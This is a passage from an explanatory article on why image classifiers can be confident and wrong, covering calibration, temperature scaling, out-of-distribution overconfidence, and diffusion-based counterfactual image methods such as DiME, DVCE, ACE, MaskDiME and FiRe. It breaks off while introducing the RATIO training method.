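# Counterfactual images and case-based explanations for finding overconfidence and class boundaries in image classifiers

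## Why can a classifier be confident and wrong?

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as bird species, types of skin lesion, or the digits 0 to 9. Its developers train it on a large collection of pictures that people have already labelled. Along with the class, the program outputs its confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that users tend to read as the chance that the answer is right. The actual chance can be very different. A classifier is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy on similar inputs warrants, and users can't detect this from the confidence number alone.

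Two kinds of explanation can expose the difference. A counterfactual image is the input changed as little as possible to make the classifier give a chosen different output. A case-based explanation presents real examples, usually from the training data, chosen for their relation to the input. Both are alternatives to the more familiar heat map, which marks the pixels or regions that a method identifies as responsible for a prediction. To judge what these explanations add, readers first need to know where the confidence number comes from and how it goes wrong.

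### From scores to confidence

The last layer of a classifier computes one score, or logit, for each class. Scores can be any real numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

probability of class k = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

If three classes have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of the scores are about 7.4, 2.7 and 1, and the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts the first class with a confidence of 0.67. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same probabilities, because these depend only on the differences between scores. The probabilities of the listed classes must also add up to one, so none is left for "none of these". An animal classifier that receives a photograph of a chair must divide all the probability among animals, and if one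 animal's score is much higher than the rest, that animal gets nearly all of it.

A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier is tied between two classes. High confidence does not necessarily mean that an input is far from a boundary, because confidence and distance are different quantities. For example, suppose a model has two classes, takes two numbers as input, and has weights (3, 4) and no bias (constant term). Its score for the first class over the second is 3 times the first number plus 4 times the second, so the input (1, 1) has a score of 7. With two classes, softmax reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−score)), so the confidence is 0.999. The boundary is the line where the score equals zero, and the distance from an input to that line is the score divided by the length of the weight vector. That length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the distance is 1.4.

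Doubling the weights to (6, 8) raises the score to 14 and the confidence to 0.999999. The length of the weight vector also doubles, to 10, so the input's distance from the line is still 14 / 10 = 1.4. The line has not moved, and every input keeps its class. Yet the implied chance of error has dropped from about one in 1,100 to about one in 1.2 million, without any new evidence about the input.

In a linear model anyone can recover the distance by dividing out the weights. A deep network has no single weight vector to divide by, and its boundaries can run very close to inputs on which its confidence is high. Adversarial examples make this vivid. An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that people see no meaningful difference, yet the model's prediction changes. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the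 training data*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and then built adversarial versions of its test images, changing no pixel by more than a tenth of its range. The network's mean confidence was 0.95 on the original images and 1.00 on the altered ones. Confidence was close to its maximum at both ends of a very short path. (Some researchers therefore use the distance to the boundary, or robust radius, as a confidence score in its own right.)

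### Overconfidence on familiar data

No single prediction can reveal whether a confidence of 0.8 is honest. That takes many predictions. A classifier is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

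ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions. For 60 of them, its average confidence is 0.95, but only 48 (80%) are right. For the other 40, its average confidence is 0.65, and 26 (65%) are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

Because ECE uses absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, a value of 0.09 could come from an overconfident or an underconfident model. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that the result also depends on how the bins are drawn. It is sensitive to small test sets as well. Calibration is also a property of groups of predictions. A classifier that is right on 80% of inputs and always reports 0.8 has an ECE of zero, although its confidence is useless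 for picking out the errors.

Modern concern about overconfidence dates largely from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which compared a 5-layer network of an older design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a version of the photograph set with 100 classes. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The large network was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy, with an ECE of 16.5%. Deeper and wider networks tended to be worse calibrated, as did networks trained with weaker penalties on large weights, though Guo and colleagues did not claim that these factors caused the miscalibration.

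Their explanation is consistent with the doubled-weights example. Training minimises a loss that is low when the model gives high probability to the correct label. Once the network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower the loss by raising its confidence in them. In the two-number model, doubling the weights cuts the loss on a correctly classified (1, 1) by a factor of about a thousand. This phase of training can still improve accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities deteriorated.

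Guo and colleagues recommended a simple fix called temperature scaling. It divides all the scores by a single number T, the temperature, before applying softmax, using the T that best fits a held-out set of labelled images. On the 110-layer network, this cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. In the toy model, a temperature of 2 exactly undoes the doubling of the weights, because dividing by a single number can correct scores that are all too large by the same factor.

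Temperature scaling is too simple to correct a classifier's mistakes. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that raising the temperature always makes a classifier's output more uncertain, and that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the scores that never changes the predicted class. It may lower the confidence of a wrong answer from 0.99 to 0.8, but it leaves the answer and the decision boundaries unchanged. Mattei and Loureiro also note that if the held-out set contains no errors, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which makes the classifier completely certain of every prediction.

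Classifiers are no longer as consistently overconfident on familiar data as they seemed to be in 2017. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested several newer networks on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found them underconfident. One of these, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time, and temperature scaling reduced its ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. But some networks are still overconfident. Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared two networks on small pictures of clothing and found that the more accurate one was more overconfident. Users therefore have to measure whether a given model is overconfident or underconfident.

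### Overconfidence far from the data

Testing a classifier on held-out images that resemble its training data cannot show how it will behave on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike that data. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the range of such inputs with a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears. A photograph of a house number is completely unlike its training images. A meerkat is closer because it is an animal, but either answer is still wrong. An ape of a kind absent from the training data is also unfamiliar, but the classifier may well label it correctly, so an unfamiliar input does not always lead to an error.

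Hein and colleagues proved that a very common family of networks becomes more confident when inputs are extreme enough, although ideally confidence would fall as inputs become stranger. These networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. For almost any input x and any confidence level below 1, multiplying x by a large enough number produces an input that the network classifies with at least that confidence.

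The proof follows a straight path from the origin outward through x. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The regions are convex, so the path can't re-enter one it has left, and because there are finitely many, it must eventually stay in one. From there, each class score changes at a constant rate. The class with the highest rate eventually leads all the others by a margin that grows without limit, so its softmax confidence approaches 1. The argument needs only the mild condition that no two classes have identical weights in a region. In the two-number model, moving from (1, 1) to (10, 10) raises the score from 7 to 70 whether or not the training data contained anything near (10, 10).

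Temperature scaling cannot help here. Dividing a gap that grows without limit by a fixed number leaves a gap that grows without limit.

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image can't be arbitrarily far from the training data, and Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images. Their experiments suggest that the problem still occurs. They scaled up images of random noise until the CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence, which typically took a factor of about 8. After they clipped the pixels to the valid range, 99.9% of the resulting images still received a confidence above 95%. The network also had a mean confidence of 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes, so its confidence should have been near 0.1.

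Retraining reduces overconfidence more than rescaling does, but only on some kinds of images. Hein and colleagues trained a second network to give all classes equal probabilities on noise images and on the nearby images where it was most confident. Its mean confidence on house numbers fell to 0.26 without any loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-100 photographs, which are much more like the training images, it stayed at 0.76. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, which scores an input by its closeness to stored training examples, gives all classes nearly equal probabilities when the input is far from every example.

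People who deploy classifiers worry most about a case between familiar images and house numbers, the right kind of picture taken under different conditions. A temperature chosen on clean images often fails on such pictures. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on satellite images that shares its main title and year with the one by Ruijs and colleagues, reports a test with simulated cloud in which the ECE was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling can make calibration worse, raising the ECE of EVA, one of the newer networks, by 0.034 on severely corrupted images. This is probably because EVA starts out underconfident, so its fitted temperature sharpens the probabilities, and corruption then lowers accuracy faster than confidence.

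Roschewitz and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of remedies, testing 420 models on eight tasks that ranged from wildlife photographs to mammograms. For a single model, adding a few images unrelated to the task to the calibration set worked best. Remedies that improved calibration under changed conditions often worsened it on familiar data.

### Sorting right predictions from wrong ones

Many users can do without calibration as long as correct predictions rank above wrong ones in confidence. For example, a hospital might accept predictions above some confidence and send the rest to a doctor. The standard measure of this ranking is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and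 0.5 means no better than chance.

By this standard, plain softmax confidence has been hard to beat. Jaeger and colleagues compared it with more elaborate scores from several research communities on many kinds of unfamiliar data, and it performed best overall. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) later tested it on widely used networks. The table gives the AUROC of softmax confidence on ImageNet photographs with added noise and on ImageNet-A, unaltered photographs chosen because they fool classifiers.

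| Network | ImageNet with noise | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Swin-B | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| DINOv2 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

On noisy images, confidence remains a useful warning. On ImageNet-A it is much weaker for every network, and for ResNet-50 it is close to worthless. However, ImageNet-A was filtered using ResNet-50. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes downloading many pictures of each class, then deleting those that ResNet-50 classifiers got right and any to which ResNet-50 gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. A network of the same design was bound to do badly on what remained. The other networks, at 0.62 to 0.73, are a fairer guide to how well softmax confidence works on hard natural photographs, and even they gave the wrong answer more confidence than the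 right one in roughly three pairs out of ten or more.

A classifier can be confident and wrong partly because a single confidence number discards so much information about the picture. ViT-B/16 represents each picture as 768 numbers before it computes the class scores. Shin and Kim point out that at any given picture, small changes in 767 of the 768 independent directions leave the confidence unchanged to a first approximation. The two-number model also loses information this way. The input (41, −29) has the same score as (1, 1), which is 7, so it has the same confidence of 0.999 and the same distance of 1.4 from the boundary, even though it may be far from every training example.

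To recover some of what is lost, their own detector, Canary, measures how far a picture's internal representation lies from those of training images in the predicted class. It matched or improved on softmax confidence in nearly all their tests, but the gains on ImageNet-A were small, from 0.624 to 0.640 for EfficientNet-B4 and from 0.554 to 0.556 for ResNet-50. Shin and Kim acknowledge that if a picture's representation is typical of the wrong class, the distance does not reveal the error.

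Even a better confidence score would not explain why the classifier made a particular prediction. Suppose the classifier of apes and bears labels a meerkat "bear" with 0.98 confidence. A heat map might show which parts of the image led to that prediction, and if it highlighted the background instead of the animal, there would be reason to doubt the label. A counterfactual image would show what would change the prediction, perhaps a slight darkening of the fur that turns "bear" into "ape". A case-based explanation would show which known cases resemble the input. If the closest bears in the training data look nothing like the meerkat, there is little reason to believe the 0.98.

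## How is a counterfactual image made?

Finding the smallest change to the meerkat image that switches the classifier's label from "bear" to "ape" is a search problem. The standard way to set it up comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a paper about loans and exam scores. The paper proposed that organisations explain automated decisions by telling people what would have changed the outcome. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refused a loan because they earned £30,000 a year, and would have granted it at £45,000. The applicant learns what the decision depended on without having to understand the program.

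### The objective

Wachter and colleagues look for an input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the new input, f(x′) is the model's output for x′, y′ is the desired output, and d measures the distance between the two inputs. λ sets the weight given to missing y′ relative to changing the input. The program solves the problem for a small λ, then repeatedly raises λ and solves it again until the output is close enough to y′.

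The two-number model from the previous section, which gives (1, 1) a score of 7, shows why λ has to rise. If y′ is 0, the score at the boundary, and d is the squared straight-line distance, the best x′ has a score of 7 / (1 + 25λ). With λ at 0.01, the score falls only to 5.6, because moving further would increase the distance term more than it reduced the score term. With λ at 1, it falls to 0.27. As λ grows, x′ approaches (0.16, −0.12), the point on the boundary closest to (1, 1), at a distance of 1.4.

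A different d gives a different explanation. If d is the sum of the absolute changes, the smallest change that reaches the boundary leaves the first number alone and lowers the second from 1 to −0.75, because each unit of change in the second number moves the score more. Wachter and colleagues favour this kind of distance because it tends to alter few variables, and people find a short list of changes easier to follow.

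Wachter and colleagues tried several distances on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their college grades, their entrance exam score and their race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. They searched for counterfactuals with an average predicted grade. With the plain squared distance, the search returned race values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Forcing race to be 0 or 1 fixed that, but the search then returned college averages of −1.6 and 8.4 for students whose real averages were 3.7 and 2.7. Using absolute changes, each divided by the typical spread of its variable, gave sensible answers. One black student with an exam score of 28 would have had an average predicted grade with a score of 33.5 and a race of "white", which shows that the model used race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race was irrelevant.

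For images, researchers usually state the problem with an explicit condition on realism:

minimise d(x, x′), subject to: the classifier assigns x′ to the target class, and x′ lies on the data manifold

The data manifold is the small part of the space of all possible pixel patterns that contains realistic images. Counterfactuals for data about students can also be unrealistic, for example when the race variable is set to 0.3, but a programmer can rule that out with one line of code. Nobody can write such a rule for photographs, so most research on counterfactual images has tried to find substitutes for it.

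### Why a direct search produces noise

The obvious method uses the classifier's gradient. For any picture, the gradient gives the rate at which the target class's score changes with each pixel value. The program changes every pixel's value slightly in the direction that raises the score, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. With a classifier trained in the ordinary way, the result is an adversarial example.

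Changes too small to see can switch the predicted class because their effects add up over many pixels. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. In a simple two-class model, the score for the target class could be a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant, with weights of average size 0.01. If the score starts at −3, the model is 95% confident in the original class. The smallest step an ordinary image file can record is 1/255. Moving every number by that amount, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, adds only about 0.00004 to the score per number but 5.9 in total. The score is then 2.9, and the model is 95% confident in the target class, although nobody could see the difference. Deep networks are not linear, but they behave much like linear models over such tiny changes.

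A penalty on distance does not rule out adversarial perturbations, because the altered picture is very close to the original. Wachter and colleagues recognised this and called an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". They suggested that the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images, and warned that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for natural images until researchers could describe that space better. Later remedies take the changes from real pictures, alter the classifier so that invisible changes no longer affect its prediction, or use an image generator to keep the search close to the space of real images.

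### Borrowing regions from a real picture

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, use only pixels from existing pictures. Their method takes the picture to explain, I, and a real picture I′ that the classifier assigns to the target class, and looks for the smallest number of regions of I that, when replaced with regions of I′, change the prediction.

The replacement happens inside the network. The early layers, f, turn a picture into a grid of cells, each a list of numbers describing one area, and the later layers compute the class scores from the grid. The combined grid is

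(1 − a) × f(I) + a × P f(I′)

where a is 1 for each cell to replace and 0 for the rest, and P rearranges the cells of I′ so that, for instance, a beak on the left of one photograph can replace a beak on the right of the other. A grid of 16 by 16 has 256 cells, which allows 65,536 single swaps and more than two billion pairs of swaps. Trying every combination is therefore hopeless. Goyal and colleagues instead try all single swaps, keep the one that most raises the target class's probability, and repeat until the prediction changes. They also built a faster version that replaces the yes-or-no choices with adjustable weights and finds these by gradient descent. On photographs of birds it chose the same swaps as the exhaustive search in about 80% of cases.

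In one example, the classifier labels a bird a crested auklet, and the method marks its beak together with the beak of a red-faced cormorant. A reader can see at once what would have changed the label, and Goyal and colleagues later used such pairs to teach people bird species. But Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, object that methods of this kind highlight regions in a pair of images without modifying either. The marks are also approximate, because each cell of the grid draws on a wider area of the photograph than the patch it stands for. Although the parts of the combined grid come from real photographs, the whole may not correspond to any possible picture.

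### Searching with a robust classifier

Developers make a classifier robust by repeatedly attacking it with adversarial examples and training it to label them correctly. Faint patterns then lose most of their influence on the scores, and the gradient points towards changes that people can see, so a direct search through pixels starts to work.

Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) compared plain and robust classifiers in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*. They fixed a budget for the total change and searched within it for the image with the highest probability of the target class, instead of balancing two terms with λ. A plain ResNet-50 reached high confidence without any visible feature of that class, while a robust ResNet-50 did so only when the search had added such features.

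The measure of distance again affected the result. Summing absolute changes, as Wachter and colleagues recommend for tabular data, gave scattered single pixels extreme colours. Straight-line distance spread small changes across the background. Boreiko and colleagues chose a measure between these two, which raises each absolute change to the power 1.5 before summing. They showed 18 machine-learning researchers the results for 94 pictures. The table gives the share of judgements in which the researchers found each property.

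| Distance | Realistic | Meaningful features of the target class | Subtle but understandable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute changes (power 1) | 23.5% | 37.5% | 34.7% |
| Power 1.5 | 38.2% | 63.1% | 49.1% |
| Straight-line (power 2) | 33.8% | 64.0% | 41.5% |

Even the best version looked realistic less than 40% of the time. A larger drawback is that the method explains only robust classifiers, which are less accurate. The one in this study correctly classified 57.5% of ImageNet photographs, far fewer than the newer ConvNeXt that Hekler and colleagues tested. A counterfactual for a robust classifier reveals little about why a deployed plain classifier is overconfident.

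### Searching inside a generator

An image generator turns a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. If the generator has learned to produce only realistic faces, a program can look for a counterfactual face by adjusting the latent vector z instead of the pixels:

minimise λ × (classification loss of G(z) for the target class) + d(x, G(z))

G(z) is the image that the generator makes from the latent vector z, and the classification loss is low when the classifier assigns that image to the target class. Faint pixel noise can no longer easily lower the loss, because few latent vectors produce it. The classifier can be an ordinary one, and the program needs only its gradients.

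The generator is the weak point. Early work used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are difficult to train, or variational autoencoders (VAEs), which tend to produce blurry images. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) add that one impressive GAN method required a new generator for every classifier, and that its developers had shown it only on datasets with a few similar classes, such as bird species. They also warn against generators that receive class labels during training. Such a generator learns what a cheetah looks like separately from the classifier, so it could draw spots that the classifier does not use.

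### Guiding a diffusion model

A diffusion model is an image generator that turns noise into a realistic picture in many small denoising steps. During its training, developers add random noise to real pictures in known amounts:

noisy image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise

The number a falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, when none of the picture is left. A network learns to predict the noise in a noisy image. To generate a picture, a program starts from pure noise, then repeatedly removes a little of the predicted noise and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.

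Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, were the first to use this process for counterfactuals. Their method, DiME, runs as follows for a photograph of an unsmiling face and the target "smiling":

1. Add noise to the photograph part of the way, up to step 60 of 200. This removes detail but keeps the overall layout.
2. Make a clean version of the current noisy image and pass it to the classifier.
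3. Compute how the clean version should change. The loss combines a classification term, which is low when the classifier answers "smiling", with penalties on distance from the original photograph. The main penalty compares structure and appearance rather than single pixels.
4. Take one denoising step, but shift its result in the direction that lowers this loss.
5. Return to step 2 until no noise remains. If the classifier still does not answer "smiling", raise the weight of the classification term from 8 to 10, or from 10 to 15, and start again. If 15 fails too, give up.

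The shift in step 4 moves the image towards the target class, and the denoising then pulls it back towards realistic faces. The diffusion model treats the kind of scattered pattern that fools plain classifiers as noise, so it removes much of it. Information about which faces are smiling comes only from the classifier, so a single diffusion model can serve every classifier that works on the same kind of picture.

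Step 2 takes the most computation. The classifier was trained on clean photographs, so its gradients on noisy ones mean little. DiME therefore runs the remaining denoising steps to the end each time it needs a clean version. That takes about 60 operations at the start, then 59, then 58, or around 1,800 in total per counterfactual. Tracing the gradient back through all these operations would take too much memory, so DiME computes it for the clean version and divides by √a, which follows from the noise formula if the noise stays fixed.

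DiME's pictures were much more realistic than those from earlier generators. The usual measure of realism is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the statistics of generated and real images are more alike. On CelebA, a large set of celebrity photographs, DiME had an FID of 3.17 for changes to smiles, compared with 29.4 for DiVE, which searches latent vectors.

DVCE, the method of Augustin and colleagues, is cheaper because it estimates the clean picture in one step by rearranging the noise formula:

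estimate = (noisy image − √(1 − a) × predicted noise) / √a

If a pixel has the value 0.6 and the noise value is 0.5, its noisy value at a step where a is 0.64 is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.78. If the network predicts the noise as 0.4, the estimate of the original pixel is (0.78 − 0.24) / 0.8 = 0.675, which is off by 0.075. At a step where a is 0.01, the same error in the predicted noise would put the estimate off by almost 1, the whole range of the pixel. One-step estimates are therefore usable only when much of the picture remains, and DVCE starts halfway through its 200 steps.

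DVCE also rescales the classifier's gradient and the distance gradient to a standard length, then combines them with fixed weights of 0.1 and 0.15. A similar method without this rescaling needed new settings for almost every picture. In a study with 20 users, where all the images were made using a robust classifier, users judged the changes meaningful in 62% of DVCE's images, against 48% for the pixel search of Boreiko and colleagues. The pixel search scored slightly higher on subtlety, 51% to 45%.

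However, DVCE at first failed with a plain classifier. When guided by Swin-TF, an accurate plain network, it made tiny changes with no visible meaning, much like adversarial examples. The denoising therefore does not filter out all such changes.

Jeanneret and colleagues addressed this problem in 2023 with Adversarial Counterfactual Explanations (ACE). Whereas DiME steers the diffusion model, ACE alters the pixels with an ordinary adversarial attack and uses the diffusion model as a filter in front of the classifier. At each of 50 attack steps, the program adds a little noise to the altered picture (5 of 50 diffusion steps on CelebA), removes it, and then passes the picture to the classifier. A change lowers the loss only if it remains after this filtering, which favours visible changes such as a raised corner of the mouth. Because the filter can also disturb hair or background, ACE then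 marks the areas that changed most, restores the original everywhere else, and uses the diffusion model to blend the changed and restored areas.

Jeanneret and colleagues report that ACE uses about 500 denoising operations per picture, runs 3.6 times as fast as DiME, and has an FID of 1.27 for smiles. But ACE adapts its changes to one particular filter. When they passed the altered pictures through a finer filter, with all the denoising steps, the share that changed the prediction fell from 99.8% to 93.4%. ACE was much less reliable on ImageNet, where it changed between 47% and 81% of predictions for zebras and sorrel horses, depending on the distance measure.

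### Cone projection

Augustin and colleagues found a different way to make DVCE work on plain classifiers, using a second classifier that is robust. At every step, the program computes the direction that raises the target class's score fastest in each classifier. If the angle between the two directions is at most 30°, the program uses the robust classifier's direction. Otherwise, it moves the robust direction just close enough to the plain one to make the angle 30°, and uses the result. The method is called cone projection because all directions within 30° of the plain one form a cone around it.

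Suppose the plain direction is east and the robust direction is north. The program then moves 30° north of east. A step of length 1 goes 0.87 east and 0.5 north, so the plain classifier's score still rises at 87% of the fastest possible rate. Augustin and colleagues justify the method on the grounds that every step still raises the score of the classifier being explained. With the projection, a plain ConvNeXt's prediction went from "chimpanzee" at 88% confidence to "orangutan" at 99%, after changes to the image that anyone can recognise.

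It is unclear which classifier those changes explain, because both contribute to the step. One part of the step comes from the plain classifier, and on its own it produced almost no visible change. The rest comes entirely from the robust classifier. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Farid, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023) reports how often the two classifiers' directions differ. Over 100 images and 100 steps each, the directions were more than 60° apart in 97.73% of cases, so the projection was almost always active. The paper concludes that the robust classifier substantially shapes the images, and that the changes can't be attributed to the plain classifier alone.

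*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (DVCE, 2023) tested the projection with a random classifier, whose gradients contained no information about the classes, and the projection still supplied meaningful directions. The paper also confirmed that without the projection, DVCE tends to produce adversarial examples for plain classifiers. A DVCE image therefore shows that the plain classifier labels the altered picture an orangutan, but it is weak evidence that the classifier relies on the features that changed.

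### Masks and fixed noise: the methods of 2026

Later work has tried to get clear changes from plain classifiers with less computation and without a second classifier. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) starts from DiME and replaces its repeated denoising with the one-step estimate. This change worked very badly on its own, but their results for smiles on CelebA show that strengthening the guidance and restricting where the picture may change fixed the problem.

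| Version | Predictions changed | FID |
|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.2% | 3.17 |
| One-step estimate, no mask | 55.2% | 95.76 |
| The same with guidance 8 times as strong | 100.0% | 15.94 |
| Fixed mask | 99.7% | 4.21 |
| MaskDiME | 100.0% | 0.71 |

A mask is a map of the pixels that the program may alter. MaskDiME builds two masks at every step from the classifier's gradient. For smiles, the wider mask contains the 5% of pixels with the largest gradients, plus a small margin, and applies to the noisy image. The program replaces everything outside this mask with the original photograph, with a matching amount of noise added. The narrower mask keeps the half of those pixels with the largest gradients and applies to the clean estimate that goes to the classifier. Recomputing the masks at each step allows the permitted area to follow a mouth as it opens.

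MaskDiME runs more than 30 times as fast as DiME and needs no new training. It also works on ImageNet, where it changed 99.7% of predictions between zebras and sorrel horses. DiME changed none, according to results that Guo, Christensen and colleagues cite. They caution that gradients on datasets with many classes are noisy and can put the masks in the wrong place.

*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the image at one noise level instead of moving it from noisy to clean. A very noisy image is easy to change but hard to control, and a nearly clean one is the reverse, so the method uses a level in between. It mixes 60% of the photograph with 40% noise and adjusts this mixture up to 15 times. After each adjustment, a separate generator turns the mixture into a clean picture in a single step, which gives better results than the rearranged noise formula. Tests on larger celebrity photographs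 support the choice of level. With 20% noise, only 87.3% of predictions changed, and with 80% noise, the FID rose from 1.98 to 12.6.

FiRe stops as soon as the classifier gives the target class a probability of 0.85, and it weakens the guidance as the probability nears that threshold. Over 99% of its successful counterfactuals needed no more than 10 adjustments. Stopping early helps in studying decision boundaries because an image at 0.85 has usually changed less beyond the boundary than one pushed to 0.99. When Zeng and colleagues turned early stopping off, the FID rose from 1.98 to 3.47 and more unrelated facial attributes changed. FiRe made 1,000 counterfactuals in 6.4 minutes, about three times as fast as MaskDiME and with an eighth of the computation. But users must train the one-step generator for each new set of images, which took between 8.5 and 20.4 hours on four processors.

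An invisible adversarial pattern would also score well on these measures. It would change the prediction, stay very close to the original and have an excellent FID, because almost every pixel would be intact. Both Augustin and colleagues and Boreiko and colleagues note that methods that hardly change the picture get better FIDs. The tables show that MaskDiME and FiRe are fast and leave the rest of the photograph alone. Only people can judge whether the remaining change means anything to a person, and neither the MaskDiME paper nor the FiRe paper reports a user study like those of Augustin and Boreiko.

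### Changing named concepts

All these methods leave the user to work out what changed. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, let the user choose it. Their system, C-VCE, has a layer inside the diffusion model that predicts named concepts, such as "smiling" or "young", and the rest of the model has to work from that layer. The user changes "smiling" from 0 to 1. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the user's concepts and once with those it inferred from the picture, and then exaggerates the difference:

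(1 + w) × prediction with the user's concepts − w × prediction with the inferred concepts

When w is 3, predictions of 0.5 and 0.4 combine to give 4 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.4 = 0.8. A mask based on a classifier's gradient limits the change to part of the image, and the area outside the mask stays close to the original.

C-VCE made changes 31% smaller than a version of DVCE that works on compressed images, and it ruined fewer faces. It also changed slightly fewer predictions (97.9% against 99.8%). This difference in changed predictions was larger when Oueslati and colleagues asked for a beard on women's faces, which is rare in CelebA. The DVCE version changed the classifier's answer in 75% of cases, often with visible flaws, while C-VCE changed it in 1.3% because it mostly left the faces as they were.

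They present this as a strength because the images stay true to the data, but it can be a weakness for someone examining a classifier. The DVCE version showed that the classifier would classify many of these altered faces as bearded, and C-VCE mostly hid this. The concepts also come from the diffusion model, not the classifier, so a C-VCE image partly reflects what the diffusion model learned about faces.

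### What each method requires

The phrase "without opening the black box" describes the person who receives the explanation. The program that makes it usually needs to look inside.

| Method | Problem it addresses | Access to the classifier | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region swapping | Invented pixels | Internal features | A real picture of the target class |
| Pixel search | Invisible changes | Gradients | The classifier must be robust |
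| Latent search | Unrealistic pictures | Gradients | A GAN or VAE, sometimes one per classifier |
| DiME | Poor generators | Gradients | A diffusion model |
| DVCE | Cost, and settings that fit only one picture | Gradients | A diffusion model, and a robust classifier if the one to explain is plain |
| ACE | Attacks that look like noise | Gradients | A diffusion model |
| MaskDiME | Cost, and changes in irrelevant areas | Gradients | A diffusion model |
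| FiRe | Cost, and the changing noise level | Gradients | A one-step generator trained on similar images |
| C-VCE | Changes without names | Gradients, for the mask | Concept labels and a specially trained diffusion model |

Most methods in the table need the classifier's gradients, which anyone with the model's files can compute. A hospital that sends scans to a company's server and receives only a label and a confidence can't compute them, so it can't use those methods. One exception is TiME, a later method by Jeanneret and colleagues that edits pictures with a text-to-image model and doesn't need access to the classifier's internals. It is somewhat less reliable. In the comparison by Guo, Christensen and colleagues, TiME changed 81.8% of a classifier's decisions about street scenes, while MaskDiME changed all of them. When the target was a different age, a face-recognition program still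 matched the person in only 79% of TiME's pictures.

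## What do counterfactual images reveal about overconfidence?

People usually make counterfactual images to find out what would change a prediction, but these images can also test whether a classifier's confidence depends on anything visible in the picture. Suppose a program edits an image so that the classifier's confidence in "dog" rises from 0.2 to 0.99, and nobody can see anything more dog-like in the result. A confidence of 0.99 from that classifier is then poor evidence that an image shows a dog.

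*Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) runs searches of this kind and introduces RATIO, a training method that makes classifiers more robust to them. The paper predates the diffusion methods, and most of its images are very small. But unlike the later papers on smiles and zebras, it also measures whether the classifier's confidence is justified.

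### Raising confidence on a fixed budget

The program starts from a picture x, a class t and a budget ε, and solves

maximise pₜ(z), subject to ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε

Here pₜ(z) is the classifier's confidence in class t for the altered picture z, and ‖z − x‖ is the straight-line distance between z and the original picture x. Boreiko and colleagues later used the same fixed-budget formulation. Augustin and colleagues didn't use a generator to keep the picture realistic, because they wanted any meaningful change to come from the classifier alone.

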